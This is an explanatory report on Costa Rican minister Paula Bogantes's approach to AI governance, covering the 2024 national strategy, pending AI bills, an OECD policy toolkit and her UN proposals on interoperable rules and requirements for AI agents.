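# Paula Bogantes on AI governance, regulation and risk

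## The minister, her ministry and the 2024 national strategy

Paula Bogantes Zamora has been Costa Rica's Minister of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications since 2023. Under her, the ministry (MICITT, from its Spanish initials) wrote the country's first national strategy on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 she co-led the discussion on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in Geneva for all UN member states. AI governance usually means the laws, standards and institutions a society uses to decide how people may build and use AI.

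Her background is in trade and investment. At CINDE, the agency that promotes Costa Rica to foreign investors, she managed the digital technology, advanced manufacturing and clean technology sectors, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Paula Bogantes Zamora* (2024). She also advised the Inter-American Development Bank on competitiveness, innovation and technology policy. Her master's degree is in international trade and markets, according to the OECD's profile page *Paula Bogantes Zamora*. She was vice minister of foreign trade before she took over the science ministry in the government of President Rodrigo Chaves. When Chaves left office in May 2026, Bogantes stayed on under his successor, Laura Fernández Delgado, and was still minister in September 2026.

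### What the ministry can do without a law

A Costa Rican ministry doesn't need the legislature to write policy, set targets for its own staff, run training or represent the country abroad. Together with the president, a minister can also issue executive decrees, which have legal force as long as they stay within existing statutes. The Health Ministry used a decree in April 2024 to regulate biobanks, the collections of human samples that researchers keep for study. Two existing laws, one on biomedical research and one on personal data, gave it the authority to do so, according to *Informe Final de Gestión* (2026) by Ana Priscilla Herrera García, who ran the ministry's research and technology directorate when the decree was issued.

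Costa Rica's General Law of Public Administration forbids ministries to create fines or other sanctions through regulations. If the government wants to fine a company for deploying a dangerous AI system, it needs a statute from the Legislative Assembly, which has had several AI bills before it.

The ministry published the national strategy, a policy document covering the years to 2027, on 24 October 2024. The strategy lists Bogantes as its general director, with her deputy minister Orlando Vega Quesada, and she signed the foreword.

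### Principles and risk levels

MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024) rests on seven guiding principles:

- peace and human dignity
- human oversight
- transparency and explainability
- equity and non-discrimination
- accountability
- sustainability and well-being
- security, cybersecurity and information protection

The list of principles changed during drafting. MICITT's draft *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (March 2024) had six, including confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property. The final version moved those two to a secondary list of "cross-cutting" principles and moved peace, accountability, sustainability and security into the main one. The peace principle, which is unusual for a document of this kind, discourages the development and use of AI for military purposes. The ministry ties this principle to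 Costa Rica's pacifist identity.

Some of the strategy's principles are specific enough to serve as rules. A doctor must review and approve any AI-assisted diagnosis before the patient hears it. A public body that makes an automated decision about a citizen should explain how it reached the decision and what data it used. Companies must tell customers when a service uses AI and let them opt out of it. But the strategy sets no penalties for ignoring these principles, and it is not a law, so a customer could not sue a bank under it for ignoring the last one.

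The ministry chose risk-based regulation, in which the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. It adapted its four risk levels from the European Union's AI Act to suit Costa Rica.

| Level | Examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Mass facial recognition for surveillance, social scoring, unauthorised weapons | Prohibition |
| High | Systems with a significant effect on people's lives, as in health care, education and justice | Impact assessment before use, human oversight, third-party audits |
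| Medium | Recommendation systems, AI tools in public administration | Transparency, periodic review by ethical and technical committees |
| Low | Spam filters, AI in video games | Basic security standards, monitoring for failures |

The lack of a statute matters most for the systems in the top row. EU law prohibits them and imposes fines for violations. Costa Rica's ministry has written that nobody should develop or use them, but it leaves the means of preventing this to its action plan and to a code of digital technology standards that the government adopted by decree.

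The other main source is the OECD AI Principles, a set of non-binding standards for trustworthy AI that OECD countries adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. The principles call for transparency, accountability and robustness, but they set no risk levels, and each government decides how to manage the risks. The ministry also adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It therefore took its vocabulary and values largely from the OECD and its ranking of risks from the EU. The two are compatible on paper, but the EU's ranking demands much more of a government. A country can follow the OECD principles through guidance alone, while a risk scale that includes prohibited uses eventually requires an authority with the power to ban them.

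### Who does the work

The ministry gave the main tasks to existing bodies. The National Agency for Digital Government is to lead AI projects in the public sector, help other institutions adopt AI and make sure their systems can exchange data securely. The ministry's Cybersecurity Directorate is to handle incidents, including failures of automated decisions and manipulated algorithms as well as ordinary cyberattacks. It is also to promote security standards for AI in public institutions. Both roles mainly concern the state's own systems.

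The ministry set deadlines later, in an action plan it issued in March 2025 and revised that August. Rules fall under the first of the strategy's seven "axes", or areas of work. In MICITT's *Resumen Ficha Técnica ENIA* (2024), the ministry stressed that this area needs a clear regulatory framework. MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) is worded more guardedly. Its expected result is a comprehensive ethical and legal framework "que no limite el desarrollo tecnológico y la innovación" (that does not limit technological development and innovation).

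Taken literally, the goal of not limiting AI development contradicts the risk scale, since a ban on social scoring is meant to limit its development. The ministry presumably means something milder, such as a framework with no more restrictions than the risks call for. But the plan contains no test for when a restriction is justified, and a company could cite the ministry's own goal when objecting to an audit.

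Most of what the plan lists under this goal concerns the state's internal administration. The national insurer, the tourism institute and the state electricity company are each to write a policy on their own use of AI. The Finance Ministry's target is to attend 90 activities a year on formulating the framework, which it could meet even if no framework were produced. A separate item is closer to supervision. By the end of 2026, Bogantes's ministry is to design a mechanism for checking whether developers and users of AI comply with ethical and technical norms. It is also to evaluate ten institutions that year and ten more in 2027.

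The plan also includes a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company tests a new product under relaxed or adapted rules before wide release. A sandbox lets officials who are unsure what to regulate watch a system work before they write rules for it. The ministry was to finish the sandbox's management model in 2025. In *Informe Final de Gestión*, Marlon Ávalos Elizondo (2026), then the ministry's director of research, development and innovation, reports that the work began with a workshop of more than 40 public, private and academic participants and was still under way on 30 April 2026. His report is ambiguous about how far the work had got, because he writes in one place that the design had begun and in another that the sandbox had been designed. He advises his successor to make it operational.

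He also recommends a framework law for sandboxes, which could extend to biotechnology, nanotechnology and medical devices. This is probably because a sandbox relaxes rules, and a ministry cannot by itself relax rules set by statute.

### AI in clinical diagnosis, from goal to result

Only one item under the framework goal promises rules for a particular use of AI, software that helps diagnose patients. This item is a good test of the strategy because health care is one of the high-risk fields and the plan names a responsible ministry and a year.

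The Health Ministry had started drafting AI rules before the strategy existed. The law firm ECIJA reported the planned regulation in its *Digital Tracker* (2023) in October of that year. The draft decree, the Ministerio de Salud's *Reglamento para el control del diagnóstico clínico en salud mediante software* (2023), was to regulate diagnosis with AI software and to guarantee the technology's safety, privacy, therapeutic efficacy and reliability. The number of the Economy Ministry's regulatory review was still blank, so the decree was not yet ready to be signed.

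The August 2025 action plan set a target for the Health Ministry, with the science ministry as its partner, to have an ethical and legal framework for clinical diagnosis officially in force by the end of that year. The plan listed the baseline for this target as zero.

There is no sign that it met the date. The AI projects that Ávalos Elizondo describes in April 2026 are training courses, the sandbox, a policy toolkit with the OECD, a national and a regional dialogue, and an assessment with the UN Development Programme. The diagnosis framework is not among them. It is also missing from Herrera García's table of the rules and procedures that her directorate wrote or updated between September 2023 and December 2025. The table covers only that directorate, however, and another part of the Health Ministry may have had the file. The government dissolved the directorate by decree in January 2026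 and moved its technologies unit to the office that regulates health products, which would be a logical place to handle such a regulation. Still, no published final decree has come to light, and one that binds hospitals would be hard to overlook.

Herrera García does report one target of the strategy as met. The Health Ministry adopted a research agenda for 2025–2030 with specific lines on AI, including disease surveillance, predictive analysis and diagnostic support. The agenda guides research and its funding but places no new duties on hospitals that buy diagnostic software.

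Ávalos Elizondo counts more than a hundred actions in public bodies and more than 5,000 people trained in AI, and he notes that Costa Rica reached fifth place in the Latin American AI Index, ahead of Mexico and Argentina. His figures warrant some caution because he wrote the text of the strategy and was reporting to his own minister as an outgoing official. But even by his account, the ministry had delivered mostly training, partnerships and studies by the spring of 2026, and not yet the binding rules.

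### Her own case for the strategy

Bogantes made her first commitment on AI policy in March 2023, when the ministry signed a letter with UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. The two agreed to develop a national AI policy, hold workshops and identify AI projects. The letter was based on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, another non-binding text. At the signing, she said that "AI has enormous potential, but at the same time, it poses great challenges", and called for people to address these proactively and ethically. The Tico Times' *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement...* gave August 2023 as the expected date of the strategy, which came out in October 2024.

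Her foreword to the finished strategy emphasises opportunity more than restraint. She writes of a historic opportunity and of Costa Rica as a regional leader, and promises that people will stay at the centre of technological development. She names transparency, equity, human oversight and data protection as the basis of the guidelines. She does not call for a statute, but a later chapter of the ministry's text states that Costa Rica needs specific regulations, decrees and guidelines for AI.

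In 2026, shortly before the change of president, Bogantes defended the strategy to the news site Latin Times, saying that Costa Rica "did not have a national roadmap in this area" when the Chaves government took office. This is her strongest argument, though a modest one. The ministry did what a first strategy requires by naming the responsible bodies, agreeing on definitions and getting dozens of institutions to commit to something. She added that the strategy "seeks to balance innovation and responsibility". For innovation, she could point to sensors and drones that help farmers save water and fertiliser, but none of her quoted remarks give a comparable example for responsibility, such as a product that a company had to change or withdraw.

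Bogantes Zamora makes a fuller argument in *Gobernar la IA para acelerar el desarrollo sostenible*, a 2026 presentation to a UN regional forum on sustainable development that she shares with Pablo Salazar, the UN's resident coordinator in Costa Rica. They call AI strategic infrastructure and continue, "Gobernarla empieza por modernizar el Estado" (governing it begins with modernising the state). They reason that a government cannot govern AI without a digital state as its operating base. They consider scattered data and weak institutions the greatest obstacles and say countries should deal with those first.

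There are good reasons for this. Officials who cannot find or connect their own records will struggle to check an algorithm for bias. The strategy cites a comparison of 109 countries that places Costa Rica's data governance below the Latin American average. A law that nobody has the staff or data to enforce may do little good and may persuade people that the problem has been dealt with.

The weak point is the word "begins". Modernisation has no natural end, so a government that waits for it can put off binding rules indefinitely without ever rejecting them. It is also not clear that modernisation has to come first. The Health Ministry could have required a doctor's approval for AI-assisted diagnoses while the state's databases were still in poor order. Bogantes and Salazar do list sectoral legal frameworks and the regulatory sandbox among the strategy's results in their presentation, although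 the sandbox was unfinished that spring by the ministry's own account. A better-run state gains control mainly over the systems it buys and operates itself. It would still need a decree backed by a law to place duties on a company that sells diagnostic software to a private clinic, and the law itself would have to authorise any fine.

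## The ministry and the AI bills before the Legislative Assembly

Since 2023, deputies in Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly have proposed several bills that would set binding rules on AI. Three deal only with AI: one on regulating it (file 23.771), one on promoting it responsibly (file 23.919), and one on the use of AI systems (file 24.484). A later bill (file 25.408) covers emerging digital technologies in general.

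Bogantes has no vote in the Assembly, but its committees ask her ministry for written opinions, and two of the bills would make the ministry the country's main authority on AI. Her personal view of the bills is hard to establish because the bill texts, the committee report and the legal reviews do not quote her, though she may have discussed the bills in hearings or interviews. The ministry's position is clearest on bill 23.771, for which a committee summarised the ministry's letter. On bill 24.484, a journalist has reported that the ministry asked the committee to remove protections for authors.

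### Bill 23.771, from ChatGPT to the plenary

Vanessa de Paul Castro Mora and four other deputies filed bill 23.771 on 30 May 2023, two months after the ministry had agreed with UNESCO to develop a national AI policy. The deputies had ChatGPT write the bill and left its output unaltered. *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* reproduces the prompt, which told the chatbot to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser and to take the 1949 constitution into account. The deputies wanted to start a discussion about whether and how to regulate AI, and expected a committee to consult experts and improve the text.

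The bill needed improving. One article only suggests what the telecommunications law "could" contain and places no duty on anyone. But the bill's main provisions were strict. Developers would have had to register their AI systems with the state, describe the algorithms, and assess the impact of high-risk systems in advance. ARIA, a new regulator with technical autonomy, would have supervised compliance, and the bill provided for fines and for temporary or permanent bans.

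By April 2024 the deputies had a redraft that named the ministry as the governing body for AI. The ministry called this "un avance considerable en la legislación" (a considerable advance in the legislation) in a letter that the committee summarised in the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (2024). The ministry also welcomed an article that tied the law to the national strategy, which the ministry had not yet published, and asked the deputies to specify a source of funding. The letter's reference number suggests that it came from the minister's office, but the committee does not name the signatory.

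In the passage that the committee chose to print, the ministry wrote as an agency preparing to take on a new job, and it wanted the leading role. The passage doesn't cover which uses of AI the law should ban or how it should punish violations, so it doesn't show what the ministry thought of the rules it would have to enforce.

The telecommunications regulator, SUTEL, examined those rules more closely in its *Criterio sobre el texto sustitutivo del proyecto de ley expediente N° 23771* (2024). Its staff warned that registering and supervising every AI system would be very complex, and advised the deputies to specify which kinds they meant. The draft required impact assessments for high-risk systems without explaining how to decide whether a risk was high. SUTEL wanted graded risk categories with matching duties, a list of prohibited practices, and penalties. But it asked for only as much regulation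 as was needed to control the risks, so that compliance would not add much to the cost of AI products. It also wanted the law to authorise regulatory sandboxes, which Ávalos Elizondo also recommended in 2026.

The committee followed part of this advice. The version it approved on 12 September 2024 sorts AI into four risk levels, much as the ministry's strategy does. Its prohibitions include emotion recognition at work and systems that manipulate people's behaviour. High-risk systems, such as those in medical devices or the power supply, would need human oversight, good data, activity logs and detailed documentation. Chatbots would have to identify themselves as AI, and anyone whose system creates deepfakes would have to disclose that the content is artificial. Spam filters and AI in video games would face no specific restrictions.

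Other articles do not fit this scheme. The ministry would still have to register, supervise and audit AI systems, not only the risky ones. Both developers and users would have to assess a system's effect on human rights before putting it into operation, and send the results to the ministry and SUTEL. Read literally, this would require a shop to do such an assessment before using a spam filter. In July, SUTEL had asked whether this duty applied to all systems and why it applied to users, but the committee kept it.

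The committee's version also lacks the fines proposed in the original. Its article on sanctions leaves any damage from AI to existing law. A company that used emotion recognition on its staff would break the new law, but the ministry could not fine it under the bill. The bill would also give the ministry a large amount of work without specifying a source of funding, although the ministry had asked for one.

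The committee voted without a report from the Assembly's technical services department, and the Economy Ministry had complained that an earlier text was general and imprecise. Some of the drafting is still careless. The article on research ends with a sentence explaining that "este enfoque añade áreas clave de investigación" (this approach adds key areas of research), which reads like a drafting assistant's note left in by mistake.

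The bill reached the plenary's agenda on 23 October 2024, the day before the ministry published its strategy. It was still there the following summer, when the Costa Rica Institute of Technology, a public university, gave its opinion. The constitution guarantees public universities independence and requires the Assembly to consult them on bills that directly concern them. The university's lawyers recommended opposing the bill because the ministry might interfere in training and research.

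In its *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025), the governing council of the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica found no direct harm to university autonomy but saw a risk that officials would interpret the ministry's powers too broadly. Under the bill, the ministry would coordinate with education authorities, promote training programmes and audit AI systems. The council asked for a clause ruling out any use of these powers to limit the universities' teaching and research. The request seems reasonable and would not require the committee to rewrite the rest of the bill.

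### Bill 23.919, on promotion

Bill 23.919 is meant to promote the research, development and use of AI. According to the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Comunicación de Acuerdo* (2025), this should follow principles such as ethics, equality and transparency. The Assembly's human rights committee had the bill on its agenda from February 2024. It received a favourable majority report on 6 March 2025 and was waiting for the plenary by mid-2025.

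The ministry would share the work with an inter-institutional commission for AI development and a committee of ethical, technical and scientific advisers. All three could call on the universities to take part in projects. The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica also summarised this bill in its 2025 review of bill 23.771, and the summary mentioned no risk levels or approval procedure. The institute's council had asked for a safeguard for university autonomy in this bill too. Neither of the university's documents makes clear what the ministry thinks of the bill.

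### Bill 24.484, with approval before use

Bill 24.484, from August 2024, goes further than the other two because it would require state approval of some AI systems before they are used. In international debates, Bogantes has called for testing AI systems before release. After the UN dialogue in Geneva, she and a co-author proposed a common safety baseline in *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*, published in La Nación. These positions concern AI safety in general and do not amount to an endorsement of this bill.

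The original text classified AI mainly by field. AI systems in "areas of primary impact", which included health care, medical research and public education, would have needed evaluation and authorisation. A school's timetable software could therefore have needed the same authorisation as a program that grades exams. One directorate of the ministry was to run the procedure and advise the rest of the state on AI.

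Sancho Rivera (2024), in *Informe Jurídico AL-DEST-IJU-306-2024*, reviewed the bill as a legal adviser to the Assembly and doubted that much of it would work. He wrote that any power to authorise AI has to match the state's technical capacity, and that the drafters seemed to have taken this capacity for granted. He also wrote that rules for foreigners acting abroad would have almost no practical effect. The bill restricted biometric identification so broadly that, read to the extreme, it would outlaw the fingerprint lock on a phone. One chapter of prohibitions had no penalties and put nobody in charge of enforcement.

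The universities objected as well. The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's council, in its *Pronunciamiento sobre los proyectos de ley Expediente N.º 23.929* (2025), asked the deputies to exempt public universities' research and teaching from state authorisation. It also asked for a guarantee that the ministry's directorate would stay out of their academic work.

On 23 October 2025 the committee adopted a redraft to replace the original text. The Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la Implementación de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2025) is properly risk-based and would require advance approval only for high-risk systems. These are systems that could harm fundamental rights, public safety or health, or decisively affect a person's access to areas such as employment, justice or education. Less risky systems would have to meet transparency duties and follow good practice.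 The text prohibits social scoring by the state, subliminal manipulation of vulnerable groups and court decisions without effective human participation.

The redraft meets most of Sancho Rivera's objections. It names the ministry as the authority instead of a single directorate, tells officials to interpret the law's reach abroad narrowly, and adds penalties. Fines range from one to fifteen "base salaries", a legal unit equal to the monthly pay of a junior state clerk. Even the maximum fine would hardly deter a large technology company, but the ministry's power to suspend a system's operation in Costa Rica would probably be a stronger deterrent.

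The bill leaves much of its substance to regulations, which the executive would have eighteen months to write. These would set the risk categories, the technical requirements and the deadlines for approval. But the law would take effect on publication, so companies could be subject to it for up to eighteen months without knowing exactly which systems need approval. The funding article lets the ministry pay for the work from an existing programme in its ordinary budget, subject to the Finance Ministry's authorisation, but the bill provides no new money beyond the income from fines.

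The committee did not include the exemption the universities wanted. A complete exemption would have been hard to defend, since software that selects applicants for a public university decisively affects their access to education. An exemption for research alone would have been easier to justify, because a system used only in the laboratory does not make decisions about people's lives.

### The copyright ban that disappeared

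Debrús Jiménez (2026) reported in *Derechos de autor frente a la IA en pañales*, on the news site Culturacr.net, that the redraft also removed the original bill's ban on training AI on protected works without the authors' permission, along with three related protections for authors. According to the headline, the ministry requested the removal.

Comparing the two versions confirms the removal. The three related provisions are probably those on training records, on voice and image, and on notices to consumers.

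| Subject | Original bill, 2024 | Substitute text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected works | Prior and express permission from the rights holder | A general principle that balances authors' protection against the public interest |
| Training records | Free and easily understood records of the training of generative AI | Technical documentation for systems with a significant impact or high risk, with details left to regulations and trade secrets protected |
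| Voice and image | No use without the person's authorisation | No specific rule |
| Notices to consumers | Clear notices on mass-market products and online services that contain AI | A right to be informed about AI systems that make significant decisions or produce significant results |
| Penalties | None | Fines, temporary bans and corrective measures |

The redraft still defines generative AI, training data and deepfakes, but none of its rules uses these terms. The drafters may have cut the rules that did and kept the definitions.

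It is less certain whether the ministry asked for the cuts. The substitute text shows that the committee adopted it by motion 127, but not who wanted the changes or why. The Assembly's legal review doesn't explain the cuts either. Sancho Rivera found no legal conflict in any of the four provisions and advised the deputies to add penalties if they wanted to punish violations of the bans. Deleting the provisions was therefore a policy choice that went beyond his advice.

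The ministry is a plausible source of the request because it would have had to administer the law and had already moved intellectual property to a secondary list of principles in its own strategy. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the only direct support is Debrús Jiménez's report, which does not establish that Bogantes made or approved the request herself. If the ministry did ask, its reasons are unknown.

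How much authors lost is also debatable. If a foreign company copied a Costa Rican novelist's books to train a chatbot, the original bill would have required her permission but set no penalty for copying without it. The redraft would let the ministry impose fines, but it drops that requirement. Her best argument would be that the redraft's "very serious" violations include conduct that related laws prohibit, and that copyright law is one of those laws.

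Sancho Rivera thought the original prohibitions merely repeated existing law. If he is right, the novelist can still rely on ordinary copyright and has lost little. But courts in several countries have had to consider whether copying a book to train AI infringes copyright, and an explicit ban would have spared her that dispute in Costa Rica. The loss of the training records may hurt her more, because she will struggle to sue a company if she can't find out whether it used her book.

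Researchers had reason to dislike the ban. Mauricio Ramírez Mora, an engineer at the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica, listed copyright protection among the original bill's strengths, but the need for permission to use bibliographic sources in AI among its weaknesses. He asked whether someone building a small AI system for a single course would need every rights holder's consent. His comments, which the institute forwarded to the Assembly, suggest that a narrower ban with an exception for teaching and research might have satisfied both sides. The committee settled for a principle broad enough for both authors and AI developers to invoke, which leaves the difficult cases to the courts.

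### The cost to business and the new Assembly

Small companies may find it harder than large ones to comply with any of these rules. In slides published by the University of Costa Rica, Rodriguez Maffioli (2025) listed high compliance costs and the effects on small firms, start-ups and research as concerns about AI regulation. He also criticised AI bills that follow the EU's AI Act closely with little regard for local needs and capacities. He noted that there was still no effective supervisory authority.

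This criticism applies most clearly to bill 23.771, which combines a registry with human rights assessments for practically everyone. It is weaker against the redraft of bill 24.484, since a company with a low-risk product would not need the ministry's approval. But a start-up that makes diagnostic software would need it, and a slow procedure could cost it more than any fine. Much would depend on whether the ministry had enough specialists to meet its deadlines.

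In September 2026 CBIAT, an industry chamber for blockchain, AI and emerging technologies, proposed its own framework law with clear rules for AI, blockchain and digital assets, as Murillo (2026) reported in *Cámara tecnológica propone ley para regular IA y criptoactivos en Costa Rica*. A known rule can be better for companies planning investments than years of uncertainty about which bill will pass.

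The OECD's database entry *Law for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026) still listed bill 24.484 as "proposed or under development" on 17 May 2026. It describes a ban on the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, which matches the original bill rather than the substitute text from seven months earlier. Bills 23.771 and 23.919 were both waiting for the plenary in mid-2025. Unless the deputies who took office in May 2026 pass a bill with penalties, there will be no AI-specific fines to enforce the compliance checks in the ministry's action plan.

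## OECD principles and rules that work across borders

Costa Rica has no AI law in force yet, but Bogantes has argued abroad for putting shared principles into practice and making national rules compatible. Her government started an OECD toolkit that helps officials find out which AI policies their country lacks. At the UN, she proposed a small set of common definitions, reports and testing methods so countries could rely on one another's evidence about AI systems.

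### The OECD toolkit

Each government must work out how to apply the OECD AI Principles, and Costa Rica found this hard when it wrote its national strategy. Ávalos Elizondo, then the ministry's research director, told an internet governance forum in June 2025 that many countries lacked the tools and institutions to turn the principles into action, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (2025). He reasoned that if a stable, technically skilled country like Costa Rica struggled, others would too. When his connection failed during the talk, he said developing countries face this problem every day.

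Costa Rica had proposed the toolkit earlier that month, while it chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. The OECD released the first version on 2 June 2026. In a post that the OECD (2026) published the next day, Bogantes wrote that agreeing on principles is rarely the hardest part, and that governments struggle with "finding concrete, comparable examples of how others made them work".

The toolkit is a website with two parts. In the first, an official picks a country and one or more of six policy areas: governance, research and investment, energy and computing, data, adoption, and skills. The official then goes through a list of possible measures, such as a national AI strategy or AI training for civil servants, and marks each as absent, planned, in progress or implemented. The result is a profile of what the country has, what it lacks and which gaps it might address first. Each policy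 area takes about 15 to 30 minutes, according to the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* FAQ page.

In the second part, the official selects a missing measure and sees how other countries handled it. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the site shows up to three regional examples, preferably from the country's own UN regional group, and up to ten worldwide. Most come from a database of more than 2,000 policy initiatives submitted by governments. Three language models assess whether each document concerns the measure, and OECD analysts review the doubtful cases. Officials can then ask questions about a single document and check the answers against the original page.

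Region is a rough measure of how similar countries are. Costa Rica, with about five million people, is in the same UN group as Brazil, but it might learn more about running a small digital state from Estonia, which is in a different group. Officials can override the filter, but they have to know which other countries to look at.

The OECD's *Scoping Note for an AI Policy Toolkit* (2025) proposed that governments rate their alignment with the principles on a graded scale, which might have allowed comparisons between countries. The finished toolkit produces no scores or rankings. Participants in the Latin American workshop, which Costa Rica hosted in December 2025, wanted a tool that would guide governments without evaluating them.

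That probably made the toolkit easier for governments to accept, but it also made the results less informative. Months before the release, Bogantes told the Latin Times that the project aimed to provide "a clear assessment of each country's progress" and to identify best practices. In the released version, governments report their own progress, and the OECD doesn't check whether the policies it shows as examples worked. A ministry could copy a neighbour's training programme without learning that it had failed. The OECD plans to add factsheets on good practice, which may help.

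Bogantes also told the Latin Times that Costa Rica had "championed the idea that this platform can be used in any country", whether or not it belongs to the OECD. She did not explain why in the quoted remarks, but the project was meant to help countries in her region design their own policies, and most Latin American countries are not OECD members. The OECD had a similar reason for including poorer countries, because it feared an "AI divide" between them and advanced economies. In their 2026 slides, Bogantes Zamora and Salazar wrote that closing digital gaps takes "alianzas genuinas, no asistencia unilateral" (genuine alliances, not one-sided assistance).

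For now, the toolkit is least useful to some of the countries she wanted to reach. It is available only in English and has too few examples from lower-income countries and from outside the OECD. It has no sections on particular sectors such as health care, so it would be of limited use for the rules on AI diagnosis that Costa Rica has been trying to write since 2023. The OECD released it without formally testing the whole system and scheduled beta tests for the second half of 2026.

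The questionnaire leaves out any measure for which the OECD has found no relevant example, so a government can't use it to discover that it lacks such a measure.

Bogantes wrote that by June 2027 she expects to be able to point to concrete cases where the toolkit "moved a country from principle to practice".

### The UN resolution and two meetings on AI

Costa Rica also helped create the forum where Bogantes later spoke. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on General Assembly resolution 79/325, which established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Bogantes's role in the negotiations is unclear, because diplomats in New York usually conduct them and the published accounts credit the country without mentioning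 her.

In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, the Costa Rican-Iranian environmental scientist Amaj Rahimi-Midani (2025) called the resolution a milestone but criticised how governments had reached it. In eight months of talks, they invited civil society, academia and industry only twice, for a couple of hours each time. As co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain bear some responsibility for this, although other governments also wanted to keep control. Iran, for instance, insisted that member states should have authority over selecting experts.

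In December 2025 the government and the Inter-American Development Bank brought officials from more than 20 countries to San José to discuss AI in the public sector. Bogantes said there that AI "must always serve people" and called for a common regional roadmap for responsible and safe use, the IDB reported. In her statement, she mentioned "solid governance frameworks" but no particular rule or standard for countries to share.

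Bogantes spoke mostly about development at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Asked about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's emphasis on ethical and inclusive AI, she called it "the right message to be conveyed at this time", according to Asianet Newsable. She praised India as a "point of reference" for using AI and said her delegation had come to learn how AI could improve education. She was a guest praising her host, so these remarks are weak evidence of what rules she wants. Her speech in Geneva five months later is much more specific.

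### Proof instead of more principles

On 7 July 2026 Bogantes opened the Dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI with her co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The quotations here are from the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, which is not an official record and garbles some names.

She began by rejecting calls for more AI principles. In her view, governments and companies lack a shared method for showing that they follow the existing ones. In Geneva she went further than in her case for the toolkit, because she wanted countries to be able to demonstrate safety and accountability to one another. On the OECD's website, a government can mark a policy as implemented without showing that it works.

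She then asked who can produce such proof. Institutions in the United States released 59 notable AI models in 2025, she said, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", she concluded. She meant that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which languages they test, which benchmarks count and whose safety certificates others accept.

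The argument is plausible, but computing power is only part of the explanation. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A university in San José could check how a chatbot answers medical questions in Costa Rican Spanish without owning a large cluster, if it had access to the model and people who could design the test. If so, small countries can contribute evidence sooner than one would expect from the figures, and they should bargain for access to models and staff training as well as data centres.

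Bogantes then cited the UN scientific panel's preliminary assessment, saying that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

She drew two limits from this. The first was that countries should not all have to adopt the same rules, because they start from different positions. In 2025, 5G networks covered 70% of the population in Asia-Pacific but only 12% in Africa, which had attracted 3% of the world's data centre investment the year before. In her view, rules that depend on fast networks, ample computing power and specialised regulators would reproduce inequality.

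But she was equally firm that respect for national differences "must not become an excuse" for systems that cannot exchange or compare evidence. If two countries define risk differently and require different documents, neither can responsibly adopt the other's hospital or court software based on the other's audit. She wants rules to be interoperable, meaning that countries can use one another's definitions, test results and incident reports even though their laws differ.

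### Minimal viable interoperability

She called her proposal "minimal viable interoperability" and presented it as Costa Rica's, so it is a national position as well as her own. She wanted countries to make progress on five things before the next Dialogue in 2027:

- shared terminology
- comparable risk classifications
- consistent documentation
- incident reporting that works across borders
- methods for evaluating AI in many languages

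Countries could introduce these at a pace that suits their institutions' capacity. Their risk classifications could be comparable without being identical. For example, Costa Rica's strategy and the EU's AI Act both rank AI by risk, and officials could publish a table matching the Costa Rican categories to the European ones. A clinic buying software from Europe would then know which Costa Rican safeguards to expect.

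Bogantes asked for tests of AI models in regional varieties of Spanish, in Portuguese, and in Indigenous and Creole languages, because models are often less safe in languages with little digital text. She said developers train and evaluate AI in only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language its developers never tested.

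Costa Rica has joined Latam-GPT, a Chilean-led project to build a language model for Latin America. The agreement includes work on evaluation methods that represent the region's diversity. El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project* quotes Bogantes calling for ethical AI "built from Latin America, with technological sovereignty".

The five items are meant to lead to mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification, but she gave no date for it. Costa Rica could then accept a foreign laboratory's test of a diagnostic program instead of repeating it. This would help her ministry, because bill 24.484 would require it to approve high-risk systems that it may lack the capacity to test.

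Mutual recognition could also deepen the concentration Bogantes had just described. If most accredited laboratories are in rich countries, small countries will mainly recognise certificates issued elsewhere, and few countries will recognise theirs. To avoid this, poorer countries would need money for laboratories and staff. Bogantes wants every country to have "the capacity to help define the rules", but she did not say who would pay for this or which organisation would do the work.

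### What she adds for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on behalf of a person or institution, raise a further problem because they can act in several countries' systems at once. Bogantes listed six additional requirements: verifiable identity, traceable delegation, machine-readable permissions, secure data exchange, auditable actions and effective revocation.

Suppose a Costa Rican exporter uses an agent to file customs forms abroad. The foreign customs office needs to know which agent it is dealing with and which company authorised it. The office's computers should be able to read the agent's permissions, so that an agent authorised to file forms can't also transfer money. The connection has to be secure, and both sides need a record of what the agent did. If something goes wrong, the exporter must be able to withdraw the agent's authority at once, and the customs office must know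 this before it accepts another form.

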